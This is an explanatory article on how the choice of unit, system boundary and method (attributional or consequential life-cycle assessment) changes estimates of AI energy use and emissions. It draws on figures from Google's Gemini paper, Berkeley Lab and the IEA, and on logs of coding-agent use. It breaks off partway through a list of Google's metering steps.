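# How accounting choices change estimates of the energy use and emissions of frontier AI

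## What an energy or carbon figure for AI consists of

The energy footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity that companies use to build and run AI systems. The carbon footprint is the greenhouse gas from generating this electricity, making the computers and constructing the buildings that house them. Published figures for nearly the same task can differ by a factor of ten or more, often because the estimators counted different things.

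Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for the electricity used by the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, in May 2025. One is 0.10 watt-hours and the other is 0.24 watt-hours, and both are correct for what they count. The lower figure covers only the AI chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres. The higher one averages over all the data centres that serve Gemini and includes the other equipment that keeps the service running.

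### Power, energy and emissions

Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 100-watt television uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in just under nine seconds. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. A billion make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a trillion make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for countries and industries. One terawatt-hour would be enough for about four trillion prompts at 0.24 Wh each.

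Announcements of new data centres usually give power in gigawatts, and converting that into energy is easy to get wrong. A constant load of one gigawatt would use 8.76 TWh in a year, but data centres reserve far more capacity than they draw. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that US data centres draw on average half of the grid capacity they reserve. On that assumption, its forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 requires 148 GW of grid connections. Multiplying 148 GW by the hours in a year would give nearly 1,300 TWh, about twice the forecast.

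AI systems use this electricity for training, which produces a model from large sets of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests for as long as people use it. Based on market research, Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, also says the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference", as quoted in currentclimatedp's *The IEA Weighs in*. Google's two figures for Gemini cover inference only.

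Emissions are a separate quantity, measured in grams or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which counts other greenhouse gases by how much they warm the climate relative to carbon dioxide. The emissions per kilowatt-hour depend on the power plants that generated the electricity, and they differ more than fivefold between US grid regions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should count the AI services they buy. Energy and emissions can therefore change at different rates. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy per median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33, while the emissions fell by a factor of 44, partly because Google's electricity became cleaner by the company's own accounting. Specialists also confuse the two quantities. The white paper states that the energy per Gemini prompt fell 47-fold, but 47 is Google's factor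 for the emissions from electricity.

### Life-cycle assessment

Life-cycle assessment (LCA), an existing method from industrial ecology, adds up the environmental impacts of a product or service from raw materials to disposal, under the international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) sets out how its four stages would work for AI models.

The assessor first sets the goal and scope by deciding who needs the result and what for, then choosing a unit and a boundary. The assessor then compiles an inventory, which lists the quantities of everything that flows in and out, such as electricity, water, metals and gases. In the impact assessment, standard conversion factors turn these flows into effects such as global warming, ozone depletion or damage to health. In the last stage, interpretation, the assessor looks for gaps in the data, tests how much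 the result depends on doubtful inputs, and identifies the part of the life cycle that contributes most.

The unit chosen in the opening stage is the functional unit, the quantity of service to which the assessor assigns the impacts. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose "a set of trained foundation models" and a user might choose a batch of answered queries. Converting a result from one of these units to the other requires knowing how many queries the models will answer before they are retired. Elsworth and colleagues use "functional unit" differently, to mean one AI computer in a data centre. They report their results per prompt, so in LCA terms their functional unit is the prompt.

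The system boundary is the list of processes and equipment that an estimate includes. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental footprint, divides the life cycle of an AI system into eight stages:

1. making the chips and servers, from mining onwards
2. constructing data centres
3. collecting and preparing training data
4. experiments before the final training run
5. the final training run
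6. adapting the trained model, for example by fine-tuning it for a particular use
7. deployment and inference
8. disposal of the hardware

Most of the 61 works concentrate on training and inference, and few quantify data preparation, later adaptation or disposal. The review also found that "life cycle" is used inconsistently, in some works for training and inference alone, so readers have to check which stages are listed. Figures for resources other than energy need the same check. Published estimates of AI's water use differ by orders of magnitude, and Fernandez and colleagues trace part of the gap to whether the estimates include the water that power stations consume away from the data centre.

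### Company accounts

Companies commonly report their emissions under the GHG Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns, such as a gas turbine beside its data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those from manufacturing the chips in its servers.

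An inventory of this kind covers all of one organisation's activities in one year, while a product assessment follows one unit of service through every company that contributed to it, over however many years that took. Adding companies' inventories together can count the same emissions twice. When a data-centre operator buys electricity to answer a chatbot query, the emissions fall in the operator's Scope 2. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* places the same emissions in Scope 3 of the business whose employee typed the question, under purchased goods and services.

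Ownership can also move emissions from one scope to another without changing the amount emitted. If the operator burns fuel in its own turbines, the emissions conventionally fall in Scope 1, so a figure for Scope 2 alone would omit them. If it buys power under contract from somebody else's turbines on the same site, the emissions fall in Scope 2, and there is no settled way of passing them on to customers. The white paper reports that roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is to have on-site generation, nearly three quarters of it from natural gas.

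### The basic formula

Behind most carbon figures for an AI service is one line of arithmetic:

emissions = computing electricity × PUE × emissions factor + a share of embodied emissions

Computing electricity is the electricity servers use to deliver the chosen unit of service. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so multiplying computing electricity by PUE adds cooling and power conversion losses. The emissions factor is the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour. Embodied emissions come from making and transporting the hardware and constructing the buildings, and each prompt accounts for a small share of them.

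Google's servers use about 0.22 Wh for the median Gemini prompt, and a PUE of 1.09 brings this to 0.24 Wh. The company's emissions factor was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after crediting its clean energy purchases, which gives 0.023 grams. The hardware share and Google's own direct emissions add 0.010 grams, for a total that Elsworth and colleagues round to 0.03. Without the clean energy credit, the factor was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and the total would be about 0.09 grams, almost three times as much. PUE affects the result less. Smith and colleagues estimate an average of 1.45 for all US data centres in 2024 and 1.145 for those that house AI equipment, and even the higher value would raise the electricity for a Gemini prompt by only a third.

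Google's sum excludes training. Fernandez and colleagues include it by adding the emissions from experiments and training, divided by the number of requests the model will serve in its lifetime.

Whoever fills in the formula has to make these choices, roughly in this order:

1. The question: AI's share of the emissions that already occur, or the change in emissions that a decision causes.
2. The unit: a prompt, a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), a completed task, or a year of a company's use.
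3. The equipment: AI chips alone, or also host computers, idle reserve machines and cooling.
4. Training and hardware: how much of each to include, and over how many years or requests to spread it.
5. The emissions factor: the average of the local grid, the company's own power contracts, or the plants that respond to extra demand.
6. Effects outside the service: growth in use as AI becomes cheaper, and savings or additional emissions in the rest of the economy.

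The formula has no term for the last of these, and whether it belongs in the estimate depends on the answer to the opening question.

### Electricity use of data centres today

Totals for the whole sector also depend on counting choices. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. The 2025 figure is about 1.7% of world electricity consumption of 28,600 TWh, a total that Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027* takes from another IEA report. For the United States, Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption, and model growth of 22% for 2025, which would bring the total to about 234 TWh. The Electric Power Research Institute gives a similar range for 2024, 177 to 192 TWh.

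Other counts are much higher. The Energy Institute estimates that US data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, as McCarthy reports in *Data centers use more power in the US than in any other country*. That was nearly 40% of its world total, which must therefore be close to 800 TWh. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 366 TWh for the United States in the same year. Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining, which may explain part of the gap. They also model their total, multiplying the number of installed machines by the power each is assumed to draw, rather than taking it from meter readings. The forecast for 2030 would rise from 649 to 782 TWh if AI servers that answer requests were busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, and drew 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%.

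Most data-centre electricity serves something other than AI, such as storage, streaming and ordinary business software. EPRI puts AI's share at 15% to 25%, according to a summary by the energy supplier ENGIE Resources, *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026). Applying that share to Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh gives roughly 35 to 60 TWh for AI in the United States. The IEA tracks AI-focused data centres, whose consumption rose by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030. Smith and colleagues track AI servers, which they expect to use 55% of US data-centre electricity in 2030. These figures are not interchangeable, because those for AI-focused data centres include cooling, the 55% for AI servers does not, and neither covers AI work that runs on ordinary servers in ordinary data centres.

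### What "energy-intensive" can mean

A simple text query uses little energy. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume now. Generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out a multi-step task can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, so a "per query" figure depends heavily on the type of request.

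Training's share of a model's energy use or emissions depends on how much the model is used afterward. A training run can use a lot of energy and still add little to each request if the model serves enough of them. In a worked example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up between 32% and 56% of a customer's footprint, depending on how many tokens the model processes over its lifetime. No developer of a frontier model discloses that token count.

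In the same example, a company spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. Converting that spending to emissions with a sector average gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, while using the provider's figures gives between 3.2 and 4.5 tonnes. According to the white paper, AI is a small share of the footprint of many businesses today. It is a larger share of the provider's footprint, which includes the electricity used to serve all its customers.

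Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but can use a large share locally. In EPRI's medium scenario, they could use more than 20% of the electricity in Oregon, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Wyoming, Arizona and Indiana by 2030.

Data centres' share is highest when measured against growth in electricity demand. Their demand rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. On the IEA's totals, data centres accounted for about 8% of the world's additional demand, roughly five times their share of consumption. In the United States they drove about half of the growth in 2025, according to IEA findings reported in The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. The 7% in that headline conflicts with the lower shares from Berkeley Lab and EPRI, but the claim about growth fits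 Berkeley Lab's numbers, an increase of 42 TWh at data centres against about 86 TWh for the country. The IEA also estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year over the same recent period.

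## Deciding whether to measure AI's share of emissions or the change it causes

An attributional assessment estimates the share of existing emissions that belongs to a product, company or activity. A consequential assessment estimates how much a decision changes total emissions, compared with what would have happened without it. The two can give very different figures for the same data centre in the same year, even when both are done correctly.

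*Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) traces the distinction to the early 1990s, when practitioners of life cycle assessment were debating which data to use. The current names, "attributional" and "consequential", date from 2001. *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) classes company inventories, national inventories and traditional product assessments as attributional. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which published the article, now prefers "allocational" to "attributional".

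Google's 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt is an attributional figure, because it assigns each prompt a share of the energy for the idle machines and cooling that all prompts need. The formula that Fernandez and colleagues propose is also attributional. It divides the footprint of training among a model's requests, and the footprint of making a chip among jobs according to how long each one occupies the chip. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) explicitly take an attributional approach in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, which traces the development of a speech model called Moshi.

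Consequential studies estimate how AI changes total emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) does this with DICE-AI, a version of the climate-economy model DICE. It projects that AI will increase total emissions unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. The projection assumes a weak carbon price of $6 per tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5% a year, whereas an attributional estimate of last year's emissions needs no assumption about future policy.

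### Average data, marginal data and shared processes

For an attributional assessment, the assessor multiplies electricity use by the average emissions per unit of electricity from the system that supplied it. The assessor must therefore choose how to define that system. Ekvall advises using the supplier's own average where a contract names the supplier, and an area average otherwise. The area could be a country, a shared electricity market, or a region within which power lines are rarely congested. Each choice gives a different share, and none is wrong by definition.

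A consequential assessment ideally uses marginal data, meaning the emissions caused by one more unit of demand. In the short run, extra demand makes existing power plants run more, and in the long run it may also lead companies to build new plants or close old ones. A very large change can alter the emissions per unit as it grows. Ekvall recommends separate "incremental" data for such cases and gives a future fleet of electric cars as an example. A national expansion of data centres is probably large enough to need incremental data, but one customer's prompts are not.

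The methods also differ when one process serves two purposes. Suppose a hypothetical data centre emits 100,000 tonnes a year and sells its waste heat to a district heating network, where it replaces gas boilers that would have emitted 20,000 tonnes. Computing brings in 98% of the revenue and heat the other 2%.

An attributional assessor divides the 100,000 tonnes between computing and heat, a step called allocation. The two products have no common measure except price, as Ekvall notes of steel and the residual heat from a steel mill, so the assessor uses price to assign 98,000 tonnes to computing and 2,000 to heat. A consequential assessor who studies the decision to build the data centre counts all 100,000 tonnes and subtracts the 20,000 that the boilers no longer emit, which leaves 80,000. This subtraction is called substitution, a form of system expansion.

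Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022), in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, argue that an attributional study may also use substitution, probably with average data for whatever the by-product replaces. A reader therefore cannot infer the method from a credit for avoided emissions and has to look at what the assessor was trying to estimate.

### A data centre on a simple grid

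Suppose a grid supplies 100 TWh a year. Zero-carbon plants generate 60 TWh, and gas plants generate 40 TWh at 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so the grid emits 16 million tonnes (Mt) a year, an average of 160 grams per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre then adds 1 TWh of annual demand. Either the gas plants run more to meet it, or the demand leads a developer to build wind turbines that generate an extra 1 TWh a year and would not otherwise exist.

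| | Before | Gas meets the new demand | Extra wind meets the new demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 100 TWh | 101 TWh | 101 TWh |
| Total emissions | 16.00 Mt | 16.40 Mt | 16.00 Mt |
| Average per kWh | 160 g | 162.4 g | 158.4 g |
| Data centre's share | none | 0.16 Mt | 0.16 Mt |
| Other users' share | 16.00 Mt | 16.24 Mt | 15.84 Mt |
| Change caused by the data centre | none | 0.40 Mt | 0 |

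The data centre's attributional footprint is about 0.16 Mt whether gas or extra wind meets its demand, although total emissions are 0.40 Mt higher with gas. This difference appears in other users' footprints. With gas, the grid average rises and the other users' combined footprint grows by 0.24 Mt, even though they use no more electricity. A household that consumes 3,000 kWh a year would see its footprint rise from 480 to 487 kilograms. With wind, the grid average falls, the household's footprint drops to 475 kilograms, and the other users' combined footprint shrinks by 0.16 Mt, which cancels the data centre's share.

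The attributional shares add up to the grid's total because the calculation divides that total among users who do not overlap. Consequential results do not add up to the total. With gas as the plant that responds, removing any single user would save 400 grams for every kilowatt-hour that user consumes. Applying that rate to all 101 TWh gives 40.4 Mt, about two and a half times what the grid emits. Each result is correct for one user leaving while the others stay, but the savings cannot be added together because there are only 41 TWh of gas power to switch off.

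Finnveden and colleagues show that the attributional footprints of all products do not sum to the world's total impact. LCA practitioners sometimes hold that they should, and call this the 100% rule. But assessments of diesel, of a truck that burns it, and of a waste-collection service that runs the truck all include making and burning the same fuel, so adding them together counts its impact more than once. The rule can hold for a defined set of products, such as everything one company sells, if the assessments follow common conventions.

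### Whether attributional results mislead policy makers

A government deciding whether to permit the data centre on this grid could misjudge the emissions it would prevent by refusing if it relied on the 0.16 Mt footprint. Refusing would prevent two and a half times that amount if gas would have met the demand, but none if wind would have.

Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013), in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, write that attributional LCA is the most common form, and they criticise analysts for often presenting its results as if policies based on them would deliver the calculated benefits. Ecometrica's *Consequential and attributional approaches to LCA*, written when the European Union was expected to tie biofuel incentives to life-cycle savings over conventional fuels, warns that carbon reporting for biofuels tended not to distinguish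 the two methods. An attributional footprint of a biofuel covers growing, processing and burning the crop, but leaves out emissions from clearing forest elsewhere to replace the food the land used to produce.

Ekvall gives the example of electric appliances in Norway or Sweden, where fossil fuels generate little of the electricity. An attributional study there can lead to the conclusion that appliance efficiency hardly matters. A consequential study would be unlikely to do so, because these countries trade power with their neighbours. Likewise, a data centre's small footprint on a clean grid does not mean that its demand has little effect on emissions.

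The article drew several replies in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology*. Brandao, Clift and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment*, discussed how LCA can support robust climate policy. Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested*, asked whether consequential predictions can be checked against the real world. Edgar Hertwich also commented. In another journal, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014) answered a further comment by Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang in *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”*. *Life Cycle Assessment Misleads Policy Makers*, a short summary of the debate from the International Society for Industrial Ecology, concludes that LCA in general, not just the attributional method, cannot predict the environmental outcomes of policy options.

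Defenders of attributional LCA point to uses other than prediction. *Coupling attributional and consequential LCA* recounts Anne-Marie Tillman's argument that it is valuable for the "identification of improvement possibilities". Finnveden and colleagues add that people commission assessments to learn about a product or to find the stage that contributes most. They also reject the assumption that only consequences can justify a decision. A buyer may reasonably make it a rule to choose the product with the lowest footprint, much as a person may refuse to buy stolen goods without calculating the effect on theft.

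These are good reasons to keep producing attributional figures. They do not justify treating the difference between two footprints as the reduction that a policy will achieve, a practice that Plevin and colleagues criticized.

### The weaknesses of consequential results

A consequential result depends on what would have happened without the data centre, which cannot be observed. On the simple grid, suppose that records for the year show 61 TWh of zero-carbon power, 40 TWh of gas power and 16 Mt of emissions. If the data centre caused the extra wind power to be built, its effect on emissions was zero. If the developer would have built the turbines anyway, then without the data centre their output would have replaced gas and the grid would have emitted 15.6 Mt. In that case, the data centre's effect was 0.40 Mt. Meter readings are the same in both cases. An auditor can check the electricity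 bill and the contract, but has no record of what would have happened without the data centre.

Ekvall describes a common five-step procedure, by Bo Weidema and colleagues, for choosing the alternative. The assessor decides whether the short or long run matters, identifies the market affected, and checks whether demand in it is growing or shrinking. The assessor then lists the technologies whose output can respond to demand, and selects the one that is cheapest to expand if the market needs new capacity, or the one that is most expensive to run if capacity is closing.

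On the simple grid, this procedure would select either gas or wind, giving either 0.40 Mt or zero, although a real data centre might cause some of each. It also assumes that investors respond only to costs. Ekvall calls it "a structured way to arrive at an assumption".

More detail does not necessarily make a consequential study more reliable, because adding another cause and effect can change the sign of the result, whereas refining an attributional study tends to settle its result. Ekvall concludes that nobody will ever know how close consequential results come to the actual consequences, and suggests presenting them as the consequences foreseeable within a chosen framework. The uncertainty also makes these results easy to abuse, since an opponent of almost any measure can find a plausible assumption under which the measure does harm.

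Most life-cycle assessment databases contain averages, so an assessor who wants marginal data for chips, cooling equipment and construction as well as electricity would have to estimate much of it.

Adding consequential results together can also count the same effect twice. In the waste-heat example, the data centre's owner subtracts 20,000 tonnes because the heat replaces gas boilers. If the heating network assesses its own decision to take the waste heat, it will find the same 20,000-tonne reduction. Each claim is correct by itself, because the boilers would have kept running if either party had not taken part. But a national register that added the two would record savings of 40,000 tonnes, when the boilers emitted only 20,000.

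Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, disputes part of this case. He argues that consequential models don't require forecasts and so need not be more uncertain than attributional ones. He also objects to citing uncertainty as a reason to base advice about future action on attributional models, which were never meant to describe the future. *Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* also defends the consequential method as robust for estimating important indirect effects, despite its limitations. Weidema's objection applies to the permit decision, where a range from zero to 0.40 Mt is a better guide than a precise figure of 0.16 Mt. But an accountant who has to enter one number in a company's inventory can't use a range.

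### The comparison of AI with human writers

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e per page of text than a human writer. The paper's method cannot show that replacing writers with AI would cut emissions, though readers might infer this from the finding.

The estimate for a human writer divides the annual footprint of a US resident, about 15 tonnes, by the hours in a year to get 1.7 kilograms per hour. It assumes a writing speed of 300 words an hour, a rate that a magazine article attributed to Mark Twain. A 250-word page then takes about 50 minutes, and its share of the writer's footprint is roughly 1,400 grams. The same calculation for a resident of India, whose annual footprint is 1.9 tonnes, gives 180 grams.

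The paper's figure for ChatGPT combines 0.38 grams for answering a query, taken from an informal online estimate, with 1.84 grams for training, for a total of 2.2 grams per query. The training figure assumes that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that ChatGPT answered ten million queries a day. BLOOM, an openly available language model, came to 1.6 grams per query. If one query produces one page, these inputs put ChatGPT's emissions per page about 640 times lower than the US writer's, not 1,100 times lower as the paper reports, but the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

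The 1,400 grams is an attributional share. It consists of emissions from a person's food, heating, travel and everything else, assigned to the hour the person spent writing. A claim about replacing the writer is consequential, so it requires knowing which of those emissions would stop.

Suppose a US publisher has ChatGPT write a page that an employee would otherwise have written. The employee still eats, heats a home and drives a car. The most direct saving is the electricity for the employee's laptop, which is 27 grams for the page by the paper's estimate. If the laptop is switched off for those 50 minutes, emissions fall by about 27 grams, or 2% of the 1,400 grams. If the employee uses it for something else, emissions rise by the 0.38 grams from answering the query. The 1.84 grams for training is not counted, because one more query does not change a training run that has already happened.

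Dismissing the employee would not eliminate the 1,400 grams either. The employee may consume less after losing income, but the publisher or its customers would then have that money to spend, and the calculation includes neither effect.

The human and AI figures also have different boundaries. The paper leaves out the engineers and other staff who built the AI, and compares this to leaving out the human writer's parents. But the AI figure includes no emissions from anyone's life, which make up almost all of the human figure. The paper calculates that, at the same hourly rate, a US user who spends a minute writing a prompt and four seconds waiting for the answer accounts for 30 grams of emissions, about 15 times the AI's own. Including the user's time raises the total for the AI page to about 32 grams and cuts its advantage over the US writer to a factor of about 43, without counting any time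 spent checking or revising the text.

Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. Their analysis excludes professional displacement and rebound effects (growth in use as a service becomes cheaper), and they say that AI cannot substitute for people in every task. They note that successful AI may lead to costlier models and more frequent prompts, that the human time it frees may bring "new unexpected environmental costs", and that writing may train people for other productive work. They leave out revision because, they say, people revise both AI-written and human-written text. They still encourage readers to use AI, calling it "likely to be less environmentally impactful than writing equivalent text oneself". That is advice about a decision, and a consequential study would have had to estimate most of the effects covered by their caveats.

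The paper's figures still support a narrower claim, that ChatGPT emits much less in writing a page (2.2 grams) than a laptop does while a person writes it (27 grams). This comparison does not depend on anybody's diet or heating, but it applies only to a single short text. On other tasks, AI can emit more than a person would. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its author's earlier finding that language models are likely to emit about ten times more CO2 than manual software development on comparable tasks.

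### Matching the method to the purpose

Ekvall judges methods by whether they are feasible, accurate, comprehensible, inspiring (likely to prompt action) and robust (likely to give the same result whoever applies them). He considers consequential LCA more accurate for decisions and attributional LCA better on the other four criteria. He leaves the choice to the practitioner, after discussion with the client and perhaps others affected.

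Experts have not agreed on a fixed rule for choosing between the two approaches. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of environmental labels. Some practitioners regard these as a typical attributional use because a label describes a product. Others answer that labels exist to influence purchases, so they should reflect the effects of those purchases. An energy label for AI models would raise the same disagreement.

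Pressure to use consequential methods is greater where public money or trade rules depend on the result. Stathatou, Thomas and Realff (2026) examine what the US Inflation Reduction Act and the EU's carbon border levy require of life-cycle assessment. They argue that assessments for such policies need to account for when and where emissions occur and for what is additional to existing activity.

The matches below follow from the question behind each purpose. The one for product comparison is the most open to dispute.

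| Purpose | Question | Method | Electricity data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory of a company or country | How much of this year's emissions belongs to it? | Attributional | Average for the grid or supplier | Treating a smaller share as a fall in total emissions |
| Finding the largest source within an AI service | Which stage contributes most? | Attributional | Average | Assuming that cutting a stage saves its whole share |
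| Comparing two AI products | Which has the smaller footprint for the same task? | Attributional, with one unit and boundary for both; consequential if the comparison will guide large-scale switching | Average; marginal for large-scale switching | Comparing figures that count different equipment |
| Choosing a site for a data centre | How would emissions change at each site? | Consequential | Long-run marginal for each grid, with short-run effects where they matter | Mistaking a clean average for clean additional supply |
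| Appraising a policy | How would total emissions differ with and without it? | Consequential, with several stated alternatives | Marginal, or incremental for large changes | Letting one assumed alternative decide the result |

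## Measuring the electricity behind a query

Energy per query is the electricity a service uses to answer queries, divided by the number of prompts, tokens or completed tasks. This electricity includes what is used by chips, host computers, idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead.

### Prompts, tokens and tasks

Prompts are easy to count and easy for users to picture, but the energy they use varies widely. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiled 134 published estimates of AI inference energy and adjusted them to a common boundary of servers plus data-centre overhead. The resulting reference values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model and 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and coding agents call a model many times to plan, write and test code.

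Measuring emissions per token accounts for differences in the length of queries and answers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends kilograms of CO2e per million tokens, partly because companies already track tokens to control costs. But some tokens take more energy than others. A model first processes the whole input at once, in a phase called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip rereads stored data about every earlier token (the key-value cache), so each token increases the energy needed for the ones after it.

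*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derived a formula from these steps and tested it on 13 open models running on Nvidia's H100 chips, with an average error of about 12%. Agents have raised the median prompt from roughly 1,000 tokens to 68,000, and the formula estimates that an agent's request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Providers can cut the prefill energy by 93% by keeping the cache between calls instead of processing the same input again. The model still has to reread the cache, so the request uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one.

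A per-token figure needs separate rates for different kinds of token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimates 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million tokens reread from the cache. At these rates, a chat exchange with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens averages about 975 Wh per million tokens. A coding agent with 95% of its tokens reread from the cache averages about 60 Wh per million. The agent appears about 16 times more efficient per token, although it uses far more energy per user request.

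A completed task is the unit closest to what the user wants. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing all the energy, including that of failed attempts, by the number of successes. Suppose one agent uses 100 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another uses 150 Wh and succeeds nine times in ten. The first uses less energy per attempt, but it needs 200 Wh per success, while the second needs 167 Wh. However, somebody has to define success, and a provider usually cannot tell whether a user's task succeeded.

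Measuring energy per task also shows whether an agent was worth using. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared setups of increasing complexity on software engineering tasks. The setup without agents used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the multi-agent setup never did.

### Why a median understates the total

Google reports a median because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest and would raise the mean above what a typical prompt uses. But total energy is the number of requests multiplied by the mean. If 99 people each ask for a short chat answer at 0.34 Wh and one person delegates a coding task at 150 Wh, the median is 0.34 Wh and the mean is 1.84 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 gives 34 Wh, but the actual total is 184 Wh.

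In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated the same effect for large models in commercial use. Their median query used 0.31 Wh. At that rate, a billion queries would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but they calculated a total of 0.73 gigawatt-hours. Spare machines, networking and uneven demand raise the total by a factor of 1.31, and long queries raise it by a further factor of 1.8. When they made one query in ten a long reasoning query, the total rose to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The median would rise only slightly, because the other nine queries in ten stay the same.

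Google's median is also unusual because it is the average energy per prompt of a single model. Elsworth and colleagues calculate this average for each model that serves the Gemini app, rank the models by it, and report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. The figure therefore includes long prompts that this model answered, but the energy used by more demanding models does not affect it. If a small model handled 60% of prompts at 0.24 Wh and a large one handled 40% at 5 Wh, the reported median would be 0.24 Wh and the mean 2.1 Wh.

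The Decoder, a news site about AI, objected that Google's focus on one light query draws attention away from the billions that people send each day. Google's median shows how much electricity a typical text prompt uses, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total use. That calculation requires the mean, which Google has not published.

### Reasoning and agents

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that reasoning queries use a median of 3.9 Wh, 13 times their figure for ordinary queries. The reasoning queries have a median of 5,000 output tokens, compared with 300 for ordinary ones. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a long prompt uses more than 33 Wh on either of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

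Agents use even more energy, though the evidence comes from a few people's logs. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these were cached text that the model reread, and only 0.4% were output. The software logs tokens but not energy, so Hausfather estimated the energy from published rates. His central estimate is 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. At Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, the same number of prompts would have used 0.3 kWh. Bahi's figure of 150 Wh for an agent task comes from this log alone, so it does not confirm Hausfather's estimate.

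*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) covers ten weeks of one engineer's use of Claude Code, with 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% of them reread from the cache. The paper's own method, which assigns energy to this rereading, gave a total of about 250 kWh, or 330 Wh per task. EcoLogits, an open-source estimator that ignores input tokens, gave about 10 kWh, or 13 Wh per task. Counting the cached tokens explains a factor of 6.7 in this 25-fold gap, and other differences between the methods explain the rest. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for requests this long.

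The two methods give about 250 Wh and 10 Wh per million tokens, and Hausfather's central estimate works out to 53 Wh. The range is 25-fold even though the two logs have nearly the same mix of tokens. Much of the difference depends on the energy needed to reread cached text, which no provider discloses.

Energy use per session also varies between users. Couch's median coding session used 41 Wh to process 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh to process around 10 million, so the two estimates differ by only about 15% per token. A user's habits also affect energy use. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task with an empty context, instead of carrying over the earlier conversation, would have cut the engineer's energy use by about 60%.

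Token counts taken from Claude Code's logs can be too high or too low. The log repeats the same usage record on several lines, and The Climate Brink found that adding up every line would overstate the total by a factor of 2.2. The main log also records only the last call of each subagent, a helper to which the agent delegates part of a task. Vartziotis and colleagues found that this undercounts delegated tokens tenfold, although correcting it changed their energy estimate by only about 5%.

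### How Google metered Gemini

Google had access to its own machines, so Elsworth and colleagues could meter electricity rather than infer it from tokens. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They listed every model that serves the Gemini app, including supporting models that route, rank and classify prompts.
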